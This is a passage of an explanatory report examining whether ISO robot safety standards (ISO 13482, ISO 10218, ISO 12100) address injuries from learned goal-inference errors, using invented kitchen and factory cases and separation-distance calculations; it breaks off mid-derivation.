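# Do safety standards for care robots and collaborative robots cover learned decision errors?

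## What do robot safety standards do, and what is a learned decision error?

Robot safety standards set out how designers should identify the ways a robot could injure someone and what they should do about each one. Two matter most for robots that work close to people. ISO 13482 deals with personal care robots, such as one that fetches things around the house. ISO 10218 deals with industrial robots, including those that share a workspace with factory workers. Much of their content concerns the robot's body, including how hard it may press, how fast it may move near a person, and what must happen when a sensor stops working.

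Many newer robots also use models trained on data to estimate what a person wants, so that the robot can help without an exact command. Such an estimate can be wrong even when every part works as built, and it isn't obvious that the standards cover any resulting injury. Two imagined cases illustrate the problem.

In a kitchen, a person reaches towards a shelf that holds juice and cleaning fluid. A household robot infers that the person wants to wipe the table, so it takes down the cleaning fluid and hands it over slowly and gently. The person, who wanted a drink and isn't wearing glasses, takes a mouthful.

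A factory robot holds a heavy casting while a worker prepares to fit it. The worker shifts position, and the robot's model misclassifies the movement as the start of the next step, when the worker bears the weight. The gripper opens too early, and the casting lands on the worker's foot.

Neither robot has hit anyone with its arm, and neither has a broken part.

### Who writes the standards, and how they fit together

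The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft standards, and the national bodies vote on them. Publication requires approval from at least 75% of the bodies that vote, according to the foreword of *Safety of machinery* (2010), ISO's general machinery standard, numbered ISO 12100. Committee 199 covers machinery safety in general, and committee 299 covers robots.

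*Current Safety Legislation of Food Processing Smart Robot Systems* (Takács, Mason and colleagues, 2023) describes standards as voluntary by default, a record of good practice on which industrial and academic experts agree. There is still pressure to comply, because lawmakers build on standards, independent assessors consult them even where they are optional, and industrial customers often ask for certification (ISO publishes standards but does not issue certification itself). In the EU, following a standard that the Official Journal cites also brings a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

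Machinery standards come in three types. Type-A standards give concepts and a method for all machines, and the relevant one here is ISO 12100. Type-B standards each cover one topic that many machines share, such as safety distances, noise or two-hand controls. ISO 13849-1, which grades the reliability of safety functions in performance levels from a to e, is a type-B standard. Type-C standards, such as ISO 10218 and ISO 13482, each cover one kind of machine in detail. A type-C standard takes precedence where it deviates from a type-A or type-B standard.

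ISO sells the full text of ISO 12100, but a public preview of the 2010 edition contains its definitions and an outline of its method. Further detail below comes from ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second draft of a replacement. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, by the safety-software company IBF Solutions, reports that ISO's members voted that draft down at the end of 2025 and that a third went out for comment in the summer of 2026. The objections it reports concern guards for moving parts and the meaning of "tolerable risk", not AI, and it describes the third draft as essentially an editorial revision. The 2025 draft is therefore a reasonable guide to how the method works, though it has no authority as a standard.

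### The ISO 12100 method, step by step

The designer first sets the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will use it, in what space and for how long. These limits cover both intended use, which follows the information supplied with the machine, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the designer did not intend but which "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO's 2025 draft gives examples such as lapses of concentration, taking the path of least resistance, and the behaviour of children. It also lists users' age, eyesight, hearing and training as factors for designers to consider. Drinking from a bottle that a robot has just handed over is surely predictable, and arguably isn't misuse.

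The designer next identifies hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to health, so a robot that merely brings the wrong mug has not caused harm. The designer has to look for hazards in every phase of the machine's life and every task people do around it, in normal operation and in malfunction. An annex to the draft gives examples as prompts, and these cover both injuries from the imagined cases in general form. It lists poisoning as a possible consequence of hazardous substances, and it also lists the machine dropping a workpiece it had clamped.

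The designer then estimates the risk of each hazardous situation. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, and the probability depends on three things:

- how often and how long people are exposed to the hazard
- how likely the hazardous event is
- how far people can avoid or limit the harm once the event begins

For the casting, exposure recurs in every work cycle and a person has hardly any chance to avoid harm, since a part dropped from one metre reaches the floor in under half a second. The bottle allows more time and has a label, but the label only helps someone who reads it. In both cases, the probability of a hazardous event is hard to estimate because it now includes the chance that a model misreads a person. The draft suggests reliability data and accident history as evidence, but a new learned system may have little of either. Under the draft, designers should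 also not presume a low risk from an absence of accidents.

The designer then evaluates the risk, which means deciding whether it needs reducing. If it does, the measures come in a fixed order, which Adler and Klaes (2022) illustrate in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. The first is inherently safe design, such as avoiding sharp edges or using a weaker motor to limit how hard a collision can be. The second is technical protection, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down when someone crosses it. The last is information for users, including warning signs. Design comes first because its features tend to keep working, whereas safeguards can fail or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions.

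In the kitchen, the first step might be to keep chemicals in a cupboard that the robot cannot open. The second might be a barcode check that blocks any handover of a listed chemical, and the third a warning in the manual. In the factory, a stand could carry the casting's weight so that an early release does no damage. Failing that, a load sensor could keep the gripper shut until the worker is actually holding the part. The cupboard and the stand work however bad the robot's inference is, an advantage that the method doesn't spell out.

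The designer goes round this loop until the remaining risk is tolerable, checking each time whether a new measure has created a new hazard.

### From a gesture to a movement

An assistant robot starts with measurements from cameras, microphones and force sensors. Perception software turns these into a description of the scene, such as where a hand is, which way it is moving, and that a juice bottle is next to a bottle of cleaning fluid. In the next step, called goal inference, a model takes a set of things the person might want and scores how well each one fits the observations. A planner then works out a path for the arm towards the chosen object, and a controller drives the motors to move the arm along it.

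One common way to do the scoring is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | reach) = P(reach | goal) × P(goal) / P(reach)

The first factor on the right is how well the observed reach fits a goal. The second is how common that goal is in this situation, which the model has learned from past examples. Suppose the meal has just ended and, in the training data, people at this point want to clean 70% of the time and want a drink 30% of the time (the numbers in this example are invented). The bottles stand close together, so the reach fits both goals almost equally, at 0.6 for cleaning and 0.5 for drinking. The scores are 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for cleaning and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for drinking. Dividing each by their sum gives about 74% for cleaning and 26% for drinking, so the robot reaches for the cleaning fluid.

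Suppose too that those probabilities are exactly right. A robot that always acts on the more likely goal will still be wrong in about a quarter of such situations. More training data of the same kind would not change that, because the reach itself is ambiguous. The designer could make the robot ask first or weigh how bad each mistake would be, but this would only change how the robot acts on its inference.

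Some robots have no separate scoring step. A single network turns images and speech into movements, and engineers can't easily check any internal estimate it makes of the person's goal.

Machine-learning engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model for any purpose. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a short technical report on machine learning in machines, uses the word this way when it divides learning systems into a training stage and an inference stage, in which the system operates autonomously. Goal inference, a narrower term, means using speech, gaze, movement or context to work out what a person wants, in order to choose a helpful action.

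### Four causes of the same injury

Several quite different causes could leave the person in the kitchen with the wrong bottle or the worker with a crushed foot.

| Cause | Kitchen robot | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | A joint sensor fails and the gripper closes on the neighbouring bottle | A valve sticks and the gripper loses its hold |
| Programming fault | The code swaps two shelf positions | The code sends the release command one step early |
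| Perception error | The vision model labels the cleaning fluid as juice | The vision model places the worker's hands under the part when they are beside it |
| Wrong inference about the person | The robot identifies both bottles correctly and picks the wrong goal | The robot locates the hands correctly and predicts the wrong next step |

This report is about the last row. A learned decision error is a wrong choice of goal or action that a component trained on data makes while all hardware and software work as built.

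The line between learned decision errors and perception errors is not sharp. A vision model is usually trained too, and it can mislabel a bottle without any fault in the ordinary sense. But anyone can check whether a bottle contains juice, whereas what the person wanted is a fact about that person, who may not have decided yet or may change their mind during the reach. The distinction also blurs in a robot that uses one network from camera to motor, because there is no intermediate label to check.

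Learned decision errors are harder to separate from programming faults. The 2010 edition of ISO's standard defines a fault as the state of an item that cannot perform a required function, and a failure as the event that ends its ability to do so. A note excludes software-only items from the concept of failure. Under the 2025 draft's wider definition, a fault can also come from a deficiency in specification or design, so a model with obviously poor training data might count as faulty. The fault is much harder to find in the 74% example, where the model's probabilities were correct and the less likely goal happened to be the true one.

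### Which standard applies to which robot

The kitchen robot falls under ISO 13482 and the factory robot under ISO 10218 because of the use their makers intend for them, not how they are built. ISO's *Robotics* (2019), a guide to applying ISO 13482 whose opening chapters are in a public preview, gives the example of a mobile robot that counts as a robot in an industrial environment when it carries parts to an assembly line, but as a "mobile servant robot" when it fetches and carries in a household. Mobile servant robots are one of the three types of personal care robot for which ISO 13482 has specific requirements. The kitchen robot fits that description closely, since it travels, handles objects and serves people. The factory robot's task is a collaborative application because the robot does industrial work in a space it shares with a worker while in use.

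A small change in purpose can move a robot into another category. The kitchen robot would be a medical robot under the guide's scheme if its maker sold it to compensate for a user's disability. A robot that serves food and dispenses medication to a patient belongs to both categories, and its maker should consider both sets of standards. If a robot could fit more than one type, the manufacturer chooses the type and states the intended use and its limits. Anyone who later alters the software beyond those limits must carry out a new risk assessment. An update to a learned robot's model could easily exceed them, since it might add tasks that the original assessment did not cover.

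The guide is based on the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. It is good evidence for how ISO distinguishes the two standards, but weaker evidence for the exact scope of any newer edition.

### Does the general method reach a wrong inference?

ISO's 2021 report on machine learning concludes that the ISO 12100 method can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery, as long as the maker specifies an intended use and limits and assesses the AI against them. The report excludes AI designed to act beyond specified limits and AI inside safety systems such as safety-related sensors.

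The report's examples support less than its conclusion claims. One is a herbicide sprayer that uses image recognition to tell crops from weeds, and another is a laser cutter that learns better ways to remove finished parts. ISO finds no added danger to people in either, because a cab or a guard separates them from the process and their safety does not depend on whether the AI decides well. An assistant robot cannot be separated from people in this way, because its job is to hand them things.

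The third example, a driverless factory vehicle that plans its own routes and speeds among people who may be anywhere, is closer. The report applies the ISO 12100 steps and arrives at sensors that detect bystanders, automatic slowing or stopping, and a speed low enough that contact does no harm. The risk estimate covers only collisions, and each of these measures restricts how the vehicle moves. None of them would have stopped the kitchen robot from taking the cleaning fluid off the shelf. Its maker would need to limit the robot's goals as well as its motion. A rule against handing over chemicals is easy enough to write, but a rule for hot soup, which is fine for an adult and dangerous for a toddler, depends on the robot judging the situation correctly.

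Adler and Klaes, safety engineers at the Fraunhofer institute IESE in Germany, are more doubtful and argue that the three-step method is generally not sufficient for autonomous systems. Strict built-in limits on speed and force make a robot less useful, so designers turn to safety functions that react to the situation. Those functions depend on many assumptions about the surroundings, and in an open environment such as a family kitchen, engineers can hardly foresee all the conditions that matter.

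The third draft of the new ISO 12100, which ISO (2026) circulated in July, includes artificial intelligence and machine learning in its scope. The 2025 draft adds limits on the use of AI, such as the type of training data, to the limits a designer should consider. It also adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to its list of reasons why a machine may malfunction, alongside part failures, software errors and cyberattacks. Self-evolving behaviour suggests a system that keeps changing after delivery, but the model in the kitchen robot may never change and still pick the wrong goal. Its mistake might count as a "design error or deficiency", which is on the list, or the robot might count as operating normally. Designers have to look for hazards in both malfunction and normal operation, so the method covers the mistake in principle, but nothing in the list would prompt them to think of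 it.

What a designer has to do depends on the type-C standard. The 2025 draft describes the procedure in an annex taken from an older technical report. The designer looks for a type-C standard whose scope fits the machine, then checks that it covers every significant hazard and that its measures suit the machine. For the hazards it covers, the designer can apply its measures without estimating the risks separately. For any it misses, the designer must do a full ISO 12100 assessment. If ISO 13482 had a gap, the maker of the kitchen robot would therefore still have to consider cleaning fluid, but would have no specific measure to apply or test to pass. It could be worse if the standard named a hazard but gave unsuitable measures for it, because a designer who didn't check those measures might assume they were sufficient.

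## What does ISO 13482 require of a care robot's own decisions?

ISO 13482 lists wrong decisions as a hazard, which would prompt the maker of the kitchen robot to consider them. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), has a clause on "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". Neither that heading nor the rules on risk assessment limit the hazard to cases where a part has broken. The standard is much less definite about how safe a decision has to be and how a maker could show that it is safe enough.

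A free preview of ISO 13482 includes the scope, the definitions and the rules on risk assessment. Claims about later clauses are less certain because the free evidence for them is limited to the contents list, ISO's companion reports and secondary accounts.

### Fifteen subjects, one of them decisions

Besides mobile servant robots such as the kitchen robot, the 2014 edition focuses on two other types of personal care robot. Physical assistant robots add to a person's physical abilities, and some, such as exoskeletons, fasten onto the user. Person carrier robots take people to a destination. The standard excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h.

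Chapter 5 covers fifteen subjects. Most concern the robot as a physical object, including its battery, shape, noise, motion and durability. A few concern the people around it, who may strain their backs or fail to notice the robot coming. Clause 5.12, on incorrect decisions and actions, takes up about one page, whereas the clause on robot motion takes up about eight. Page counts are a crude measure, and a short rule can be strict, but the standard evidently covers motion hazards, such as falling over, in more detail than bad decisions.

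### When is a decision wrong?

ISO 13482 requires a maker to apply the whole ISO 12100 method. It also lists eight matters that "shall" receive particular consideration when the maker looks for hazards (in these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation). The first is "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot and possible hazards from wrong decisions".

Those words cover a learned decision error. They apply even if nothing has failed, and they mention uncertainty, which was the problem in the example where the robot put the chance of cleaning at 74% and the person wanted a drink. The second item on the list is the differing knowledge, experience and physical condition of users, which covers the person without glasses.

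ISO 13482 also lists "uncertainty of safety-related objects to be handled" as something for makers of mobile servant robots to consider, but read literally, this item does not cover the cleaning fluid. The standard defines a safety-related object as a person, domestic animal or piece of property that needs protection from harm, so the item is about robots handling things that could be harmed, not things that are poisonous. The definition of a "safety-related obstacle" does include things that can cause harm, but only through contact or collision with the robot, whereas the cleaning fluid harms the person who drinks it. Whether the standard covers the kitchen case therefore depends on the item about wrong decisions.

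The standard's own definitions don't include "decision", which leaves some room to argue about what makes one wrong. A wrong decision could be any that doesn't match what the person wanted, which would include bringing juice to someone who wanted water, although no hazard follows. It could also mean only a bad choice given the information available to the robot at the time. A maker might then argue that reaching for the cleaning fluid was correct, since cleaning was the more likely goal.

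I doubt that a careful assessor would accept this.

Whether a choice is good depends on how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is. Accepting a 26% chance of handing cleaning fluid to a thirsty person is a poor choice when the robot could have asked.

The maker could also argue from the definition of autonomous mode. In that mode the robot "accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention", which presupposes that somebody has assigned a mission. The kitchen robot worked out its own mission from a gesture, but its maker could call the gesture a command and blame the accident on the command being unclear. This argument is weak, because ISO states in its 2019 guide to applying the standard that users are not responsible for harm from a robot's autonomous decisions when they use it as intended.

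### Better decisions or milder consequences

According to secondary accounts, the general requirement of clause 5.12 is that the robot be designed so that wrong decisions and incorrect actions do not cause an unacceptable risk of harm. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from BSI, the UK's national standards body, describes two ways for the maker to meet this requirement, which are reducing the chance that the robot decides wrongly and reducing the risk that anyone gets hurt if it does.

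BSI illustrates this with a person carrier robot, which should make sure its passenger is sitting correctly before it sets off and should stop only where the passenger can safely get out. Both decisions depend on facts a machine can check. A pressure sensor can show whether someone is in the seat, and a map can mark the safe stopping places. No sensor measures whether a person wants a drink, so improving the decision is much more promising for BSI's example than for goal inference.

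Invented figures show the difference for the kitchen robot. Suppose it meets 1,000 ambiguous reaches like the one in the 74% example and always acts on the likelier goal. It will hand cleaning fluid to someone who wanted a drink about 260 times. If the person drinks it before noticing in one of every 500 such cases, there will be roughly one poisoning for every 2,000 reaches.

The maker could add a microphone, so the robot also uses what the person has just said. If that halves the wrong guesses, the rate falls to about one poisoning in 4,000 reaches. Or the maker could leave the guesses as they are and add the barcode check on handovers. If the check catches 99 bottles out of 100, the rate falls to about one in 190,000.

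Limiting the consequences does much better on these numbers, but the robot now refuses to help the 740 people who really did want to clean. The check also relies on the barcode matching the contents, and some people pour cleaning fluid into old juice bottles.

In its guide, ISO advises manufacturers to judge carefully which actions and decisions a robot can carry out on its own without unacceptable risk. A less drastic option would therefore be to let the kitchen robot fetch towels and mugs without asking, but have it ask the user before it takes anything from the shelf with the chemicals. This would restore some help to the people who want to clean. The robot would need to name the product, because the result would depend on the user's answer, and a distracted person may well say yes to "Do you want this?"

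A warning in the manual would help very little. ISO 13482 describes personal care robots as serving users "irrespective of age or capability", so the maker has to expect that some users won't be able to read the warning and others will have forgotten it.

### How safe is safe enough?

The standard's rules on risk assessment set no numerical limit for acceptable risk from wrong decisions. The acceptable level depends on the application and the intended use. Manufacturers design their own methods of estimating risk for each case and must then prove that the remaining risk is acceptable.

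A maker who uses numbers must validate the method used to get them, and a maker who borrows numbers from elsewhere must show that they suit the case. The figure of one in 500 people drinking before they notice would therefore need evidence. Testing it with real cleaning fluid would be unethical, so the maker would need a harmless substitute and a reason to think that people treat it the same way.

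An obvious criticism is that the manufacturer chooses the method, the threshold and the evidence for assessing its own robot, and the standard gives no criterion for when those choices are too lax. Two manufacturers could build the same kitchen robot, reach opposite conclusions about whether it may hand over chemicals, and both cite clause 5.12.

A single threshold might be meaningless because personal care robots differ so much. The 2014 edition had no complete set of numbers for collisions either, and it notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for impacts at the time. Even when a requirement has no number, the manufacturer must still write down a justification that others can challenge. BSI points out that after a serious incident, a court could use the standard as a benchmark of best practice even if the company had never claimed to follow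 it.

This reply is weaker now than it was in 2014, because ISO has since done much more about collisions than about decisions. In 2020 ISO published a companion report on test methods for personal care robots. The report includes a test of injury parameters in a collision, with pass/fail criteria, and fifteen tests of whether a mobile robot stays stable as it travels, covering slopes, steps, gaps and slippery patches on one side. Its chapter on the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions contains only one specific test, for object identification.

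The kitchen robot could pass that test perfectly and still cause the poisoning, since it recognised both bottles. The test is worthwhile because it would catch perception errors, but a good score could give a maker false confidence about goal inference. ISO allows makers to use other tests if their risk assessment supports them, so the kitchen robot's maker may write its own, though there is no ISO test of goal inference to start from.

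### The safety functions act on movement

Some protective measures depend on the robot's control system, and chapter 6 sets requirements for how well those parts must work. The contents list includes:

- stopping the robot
- keeping it inside permitted spaces
- limiting its speed and its force
- sensing people, obstacles and the ground
- keeping it stable
- preventing sudden fast joint movements near a "singularity", an arm position where the usual calculations break down

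The rest of the chapter deals with the user interface, operating modes and manual controls. No heading mentions choosing a goal. Slides by Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing engineering and automation, describe such functions similarly. Their examples are monitoring the force of an arm and detecting that a person is present.

The definitions follow the same pattern. A "safeguarded space" is an area in which the robot reacts if it detects something that needs protection, perhaps by changing its path, slowing down, stopping or limiting its force. These reactions are useful in a kitchen, where a robot could seriously hurt someone by swinging its arm into their face. They don't address the danger from the bottle, and stopping doesn't help once the person is holding it. After the handover, the robot could stand still, present no impending hazard of its own, and so meet the standard's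 definition of a "safe state" while the person drinks.

The 2019 guide treats a handover in much the same way, as an example of intended physical contact for which the maker should limit forces so that the user feels no pain or discomfort. Only the clause on decisions seems to cover whether the user should be receiving the object at all.

A maker can still build a safety function that checks the robot's goal. The barcode check would be one, because its failure would immediately raise the risk. The maker would then have to show that the check is reliable enough, using the performance levels of ISO 13849-1 or a comparable scheme. ISO 13482 also defines "software limits" as restrictions on the robot's operational parameters. Its examples are space, speed and force, followed by "etc.", so a list of forbidden objects might qualify. In both cases, the engineering effort goes into a simple check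 around the learned model, and the model itself doesn't have to become more reliable.

### ISO expected the clause to grow

In its 2019 guide, ISO explains the brief treatment of decisions by describing the autonomy of personal care robots as "still considerably low" and often limited to simple decisions. It therefore assumes that the manufacturer, not the robot, carries full responsibility for what the robot does autonomously.

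This is an assumption in a guidance document, so it doesn't settle who pays after an accident. But it implies that the kitchen robot's maker has to design for the difficult cases and can't leave them to the customer's common sense, at least when customers use the robot for its intended purpose.

In the guide, ISO also expected robots to become more autonomous and make more complex decisions, and considered the clause on decisions "likely to be expanded in future revisions". A revision is now well advanced, so we can check whether it expands the clause.

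The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2020, was still current in June 2026. ISO put a draft of the second edition to a vote between August and November 2024. The final draft reached the formal approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to the project record kept by ISO's Serbian member body, and ISO's own page still showed it at that stage in June 2026. The catalogue entry for the European version of ISO's draft gives a publication date of 22 March 2026 but lists the document as not published.

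### What the 2024 draft changes

| | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in scope | Personal care robots, especially servants, physical assistants and person carriers | Service robots for personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or wearable |
| Who or what needs protection | People, and where appropriate domestic animals and property | Primarily people |
| Clause on decisions | 5.12, about one page | 4.12, about one page |
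| Required performance of safety functions | About two pages | A short clause and a binding annex of about 17 pages |
| Page on which the bibliography starts | 77 | 122 |

The document has grown by more than half, but the clause on decisions has hardly grown. The clause's heading no longer includes the words "hazards due to incorrect", but other headings became shorter in the same way, so this probably means nothing. Like the clauses on static electricity and robot shape, the clause has separate parts for general requirements, safe design, safeguards, information for users, and checking that the measures work.

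The main changes listed in the foreword are a new structure, the removal of person carriers, new clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts, and detailed coverage of wearable robots. The list does not include autonomous decisions. ISO may have improved the clause on autonomous decisions without making it longer, but the clause's length and headings, together with the list of changes, suggest that the expansion ISO predicted in 2019 had not happened by 2024.

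BSI's examples of a good decision are checking that the passenger is seated and choosing a safe place to stop. Both concern person carriers, which the draft no longer covers. They are also easy decisions, but the draft still covers household servant robots, whose decisions often depend on what someone thinks or wants.

Wearable robots gain the most from the draft, which gives them a chapter of about ten pages, including a clause on "unharmonized and uncoordinated motion" between the robot and its wearer. A learned decision error can have a similar effect. If an exoskeleton infers that its wearer wants to sit down when the wearer wants to take a step, the two will pull in different directions. A maker who follows the chapter would have to deal with the resulting forces on the wearer's joints, whatever caused them. This works because the wrong inference affects how the wearer's body moves.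 The kitchen robot's movement looks normal even when it picks the wrong bottle.

### A narrower idea of harm

Under the 2014 edition, a maker could have to protect property or pets as well as people, depending on the robot's intended use. The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety". The word "primarily" leaves a little room for other harms, but the scope no longer explicitly mentions animals or property.

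A robot that misreads people's goals would often damage things long before it injured anyone. It might infer that a person wants the table cleared and put a hearing aid in the dishwasher, or let the dog escape by opening the back door for someone who was only looking out of the window. A standard that counts these accidents as harm gives the maker a reason to record and reduce them. They could also be a useful warning, since a model that misjudges a hearing aid may later misjudge cleaning fluid. But a maker with a limited budget for safety work should probably spend it on preventing poisonings before preventing damage to belongings, which is a reason to prefer the narrower scope.

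It is also unclear whether ISO 13482 covers some harms to people. BSI lists help with dressing and bathing among the tasks of personal care robots. If a robot wrongly inferred that someone wanted help undressing and began to pull at their clothes, it might stay within every force limit and leave no mark, yet few people would call that a minor error. The 2014 edition has a clause that covers stress, and the draft has a part on mental stress, so a maker shouldn't ignore the case. But BSI states that ethical issues are outside the standard and that other standards would deal with them. This division has some merit, since engineers can measure a force more easily than an indignity. However, a robot could comply with ISO 13482 and still treat people in ways they would find intolerable.

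### References fixed by year

The draft lists more than forty other documents as indispensable for applying it, including standards for salt-spray tests and paint defects. None of their titles mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. One is a technical specification for sensors that protect people. It is relevant to whether a robot detects someone but, judging by its title, has little to do with whether the robot understands them.

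Like the 2014 standard, the draft also cites the 2010 edition of ISO 12100, and a dated reference covers only the edition cited. The AI additions in the planned new edition would therefore not automatically apply to service robots. The 2010 method would still cover the kitchen robot's mistake, but a maker would not have to consider limits on training data, for instance, merely because ISO had added them to the general standard. ISO would first have to change the date in the reference, either in the final draft or in a later amendment.

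## What do ISO 10218 and its collaborative-robot guidance limit?

ISO 10218 limits where an industrial robot may move, how close it may come to a worker and how hard it may hit one. Its contents lists show no clause on wrong decisions, whereas ISO 13482 has one. If the factory robot misreads the worker and opens its gripper early, the numerical limits do almost nothing to protect the worker's foot from the falling casting. That protection depends on whether the risk assessment considered dropped castings.

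ISO sells both parts of the 2025 edition, but free previews include the contents lists, scopes and main changes. The most detailed free source for the rest is *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause.

### One part for the robot, one for the job

Part 1 is for manufacturers. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine because an arm can't do anything useful without a tool and a task. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), is for integrators, who turn an arm into a working installation by adding a gripper, sensors, a program and safeguards.

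Part 2 covers the "robot application", which it defines as a machine made up of the robot system, the workpieces, the task program and supporting equipment. The 2011 edition concentrated on the robot system, meaning the arm, its tool and the equipment the tool needs. Under the new definition, the casting is part of the machine that the integrator has to make safe. The learned model arguably is too, since its output determines when the program moves to the next step.

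The duties in Part 2 apply to whoever does the integration. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the working group that revised the standard, says this includes factories that buy the equipment and put it together themselves. Many factories do this and may think that Part 2 doesn't apply to them.

Both parts of ISO 10218 exclude medical robots, robots that lift people, service robots to which the public has access, and household products such as kitchen robots. They also exclude hazards from loads that could be dangerous by nature, such as molten metal or acids. A cold casting is dangerous because it is heavy and somebody is standing under it, so it is probably still covered. A casting straight from the furnace is harder to classify. Its heat could bring it under the exclusion, but the introduction uses a hot metal bolt as an ordinary example of how risks differ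 between applications.

### Small robots, hackers and the end of the "cobot"

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 divides robots into two classes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons (N) and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. All other robots are Class II. A binding annex specifies how to test the maximum force. Class I safety functions need only performance level b, while Class II safety functions need level d.

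If the casting weighs 12 kg, the factory robot must exert about 118 N just to hold it up, so the robot belongs in Class II.

The 2011 edition also required redundancy by default, so that a single fault could not disable a safety function. The new edition instead accepts a low enough rate of dangerous failures. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices gives this rate as 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous running. One of the member's objections to the old rule was that systematic failures are more of a concern than random hardware failures in complex technology. A gripper opening on a mistaken cue doesn't count toward this rate unless the integrator has made the release a safety function.

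The new edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements to both parts. The manufacturer and the integrator must each assess the threats and take measures against unauthorised access. The edition also has rules for software safety settings, including checksums that reveal whether a setting has changed. An integrator could also use a checksum to confirm that nobody has altered the learned model, but an unaltered model can still misread a worker.

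The committee also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that collaboration relates to the application and not to the robot alone, so only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. An arm that is harmless when handing over a box of tissues might be dangerous with a casting. This change helps with learned decision errors, because the harm from a wrong decision depends largely on what the robot is holding and where the person is standing.

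### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO first gave detailed guidance on shared workspaces in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), which described four methods of collaborative operation. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes most of the specification's requirements. Those for the robot's own capabilities are in Part 1, and most of the others are in Part 2.

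| Method in 2016 | How it protects the worker | What the 2025 edition did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | The robot stands still while the worker is in the shared space | Renamed it "monitored standstill" and listed it with the general safety functions |
| Hand guiding | The robot moves only as the worker leads it by hand | Kept it as "hand-guided control" |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot slows or stops before the worker can reach it | Kept it and moved the distance formula into a binding annex |
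| Power and force limiting | The robot may touch the worker, but only gently | Kept it, with the body limits in an advisory annex and new rules on assessing contact |

Monitored stop and hand guiding prevent a robot from moving independently near a person. Švarný and Hoffmann (2018), in *Safety of human-robot interaction through tactile sensors and peripersonal space representations*, therefore regard the other two methods as the real challenge. Only those two methods need a calculation.

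The body limits are in an informative annex, which means they are advisory, but the main text refers to the annex. Hartmann and colleagues report a new requirement to measure forces and pressures when validating an application. An integrator who used different limits would presumably have to justify them. The limits may also change. ISO warned in its 2016 specification that its values would probably evolve, and NSAI, the Irish standards body, lists a new document on biomechanical thresholds, ISO 15066-1, in the work programme in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

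### How far away must the worker be?

ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared space. The formula is in the paid text, so the version below is the one engineers usually quote from the 2016 specification. Each term accounts for something that happens when a worker walks towards a moving robot.

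After the sensor detects the worker, the control system takes a reaction time, T_r, to start braking, and the robot then takes a stopping time, T_s, to come to rest. The worker keeps walking at speed v_h and covers a distance of v_h × (T_r + T_s) in that time.

The robot also keeps moving at speed v_r until the brakes act, covering a distance of v_r × T_r, and then travels a further stopping distance, S_s, while braking.

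The last three terms allow for imperfect sensing. A hand may get some way into the monitored zone before the sensor registers it, and the intrusion distance, C, allows for this. Z_d is the uncertainty in the worker's measured position and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's. Altogether:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a safety test protocol, uses a shorter formula that includes only the worker's movement, the intrusion distance and a Z_D term. The formula applies to the distance left after the robot has fully stopped, which would explain why it omits the robot's own travel.

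Suppose the factory robot swings the casting towards the worker at 0.5 m/s, and takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.4 s to stop. These values are invented. Machine-safety calculations usually assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s.

- The worker walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m.
- The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before braking and, if it brakes evenly, 0.10 m while braking.
- The intrusion distance is 0.20 m, and the two uncertainties are 0.04 m and 0.01 m.

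The total is 1.20 m, so the robot has to start stopping while the worker is still at least that far away. The worker walks two-thirds of that distance. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.2 s and the distance falls to 0.78 m, mostly because the worker has less time to walk toward the robot.

Brakes wear, so a safety distance that an integrator bases on the stopping time measured on the first day may be too short a few years later. The revised edition of ISO 13855, the general standard for placing safeguards, includes new supplements that designers must consider adding to the distance, according to DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers. The trade magazine Motion and Mechatronics lists weakening brakes among the reasons for them. But Part 2 of ISO 10218 cites the 2010 edition, so the supplements don't apply automatically to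 robots.

### How fast may the robot touch a hand?

Power and force limiting allows contact, so the integrator must calculate a speed at which contact is tolerable. The calculation treats the body part as a spring with a mass attached. The free preview of the 2016 specification does not include the annex that gives the formula and the body values. The formula follows from basic mechanics, but the hand values below are those engineers commonly quote from the annex, so an integrator should check them against the paid text.

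When a robot of effective mass m_R meets a hand of effective mass m_H at relative speed v, the energy available to squeeze the hand is ½μv². Here μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, because a light object gets pushed away before it can absorb much energy. A spring of stiffness k that is pressed until it pushes back with force F has stored F²/2k. At the moment of greatest compression all the available energy is in the spring, so ½μv² = F²/2k. Solving for the speed at which the force just reaches its limit gives:

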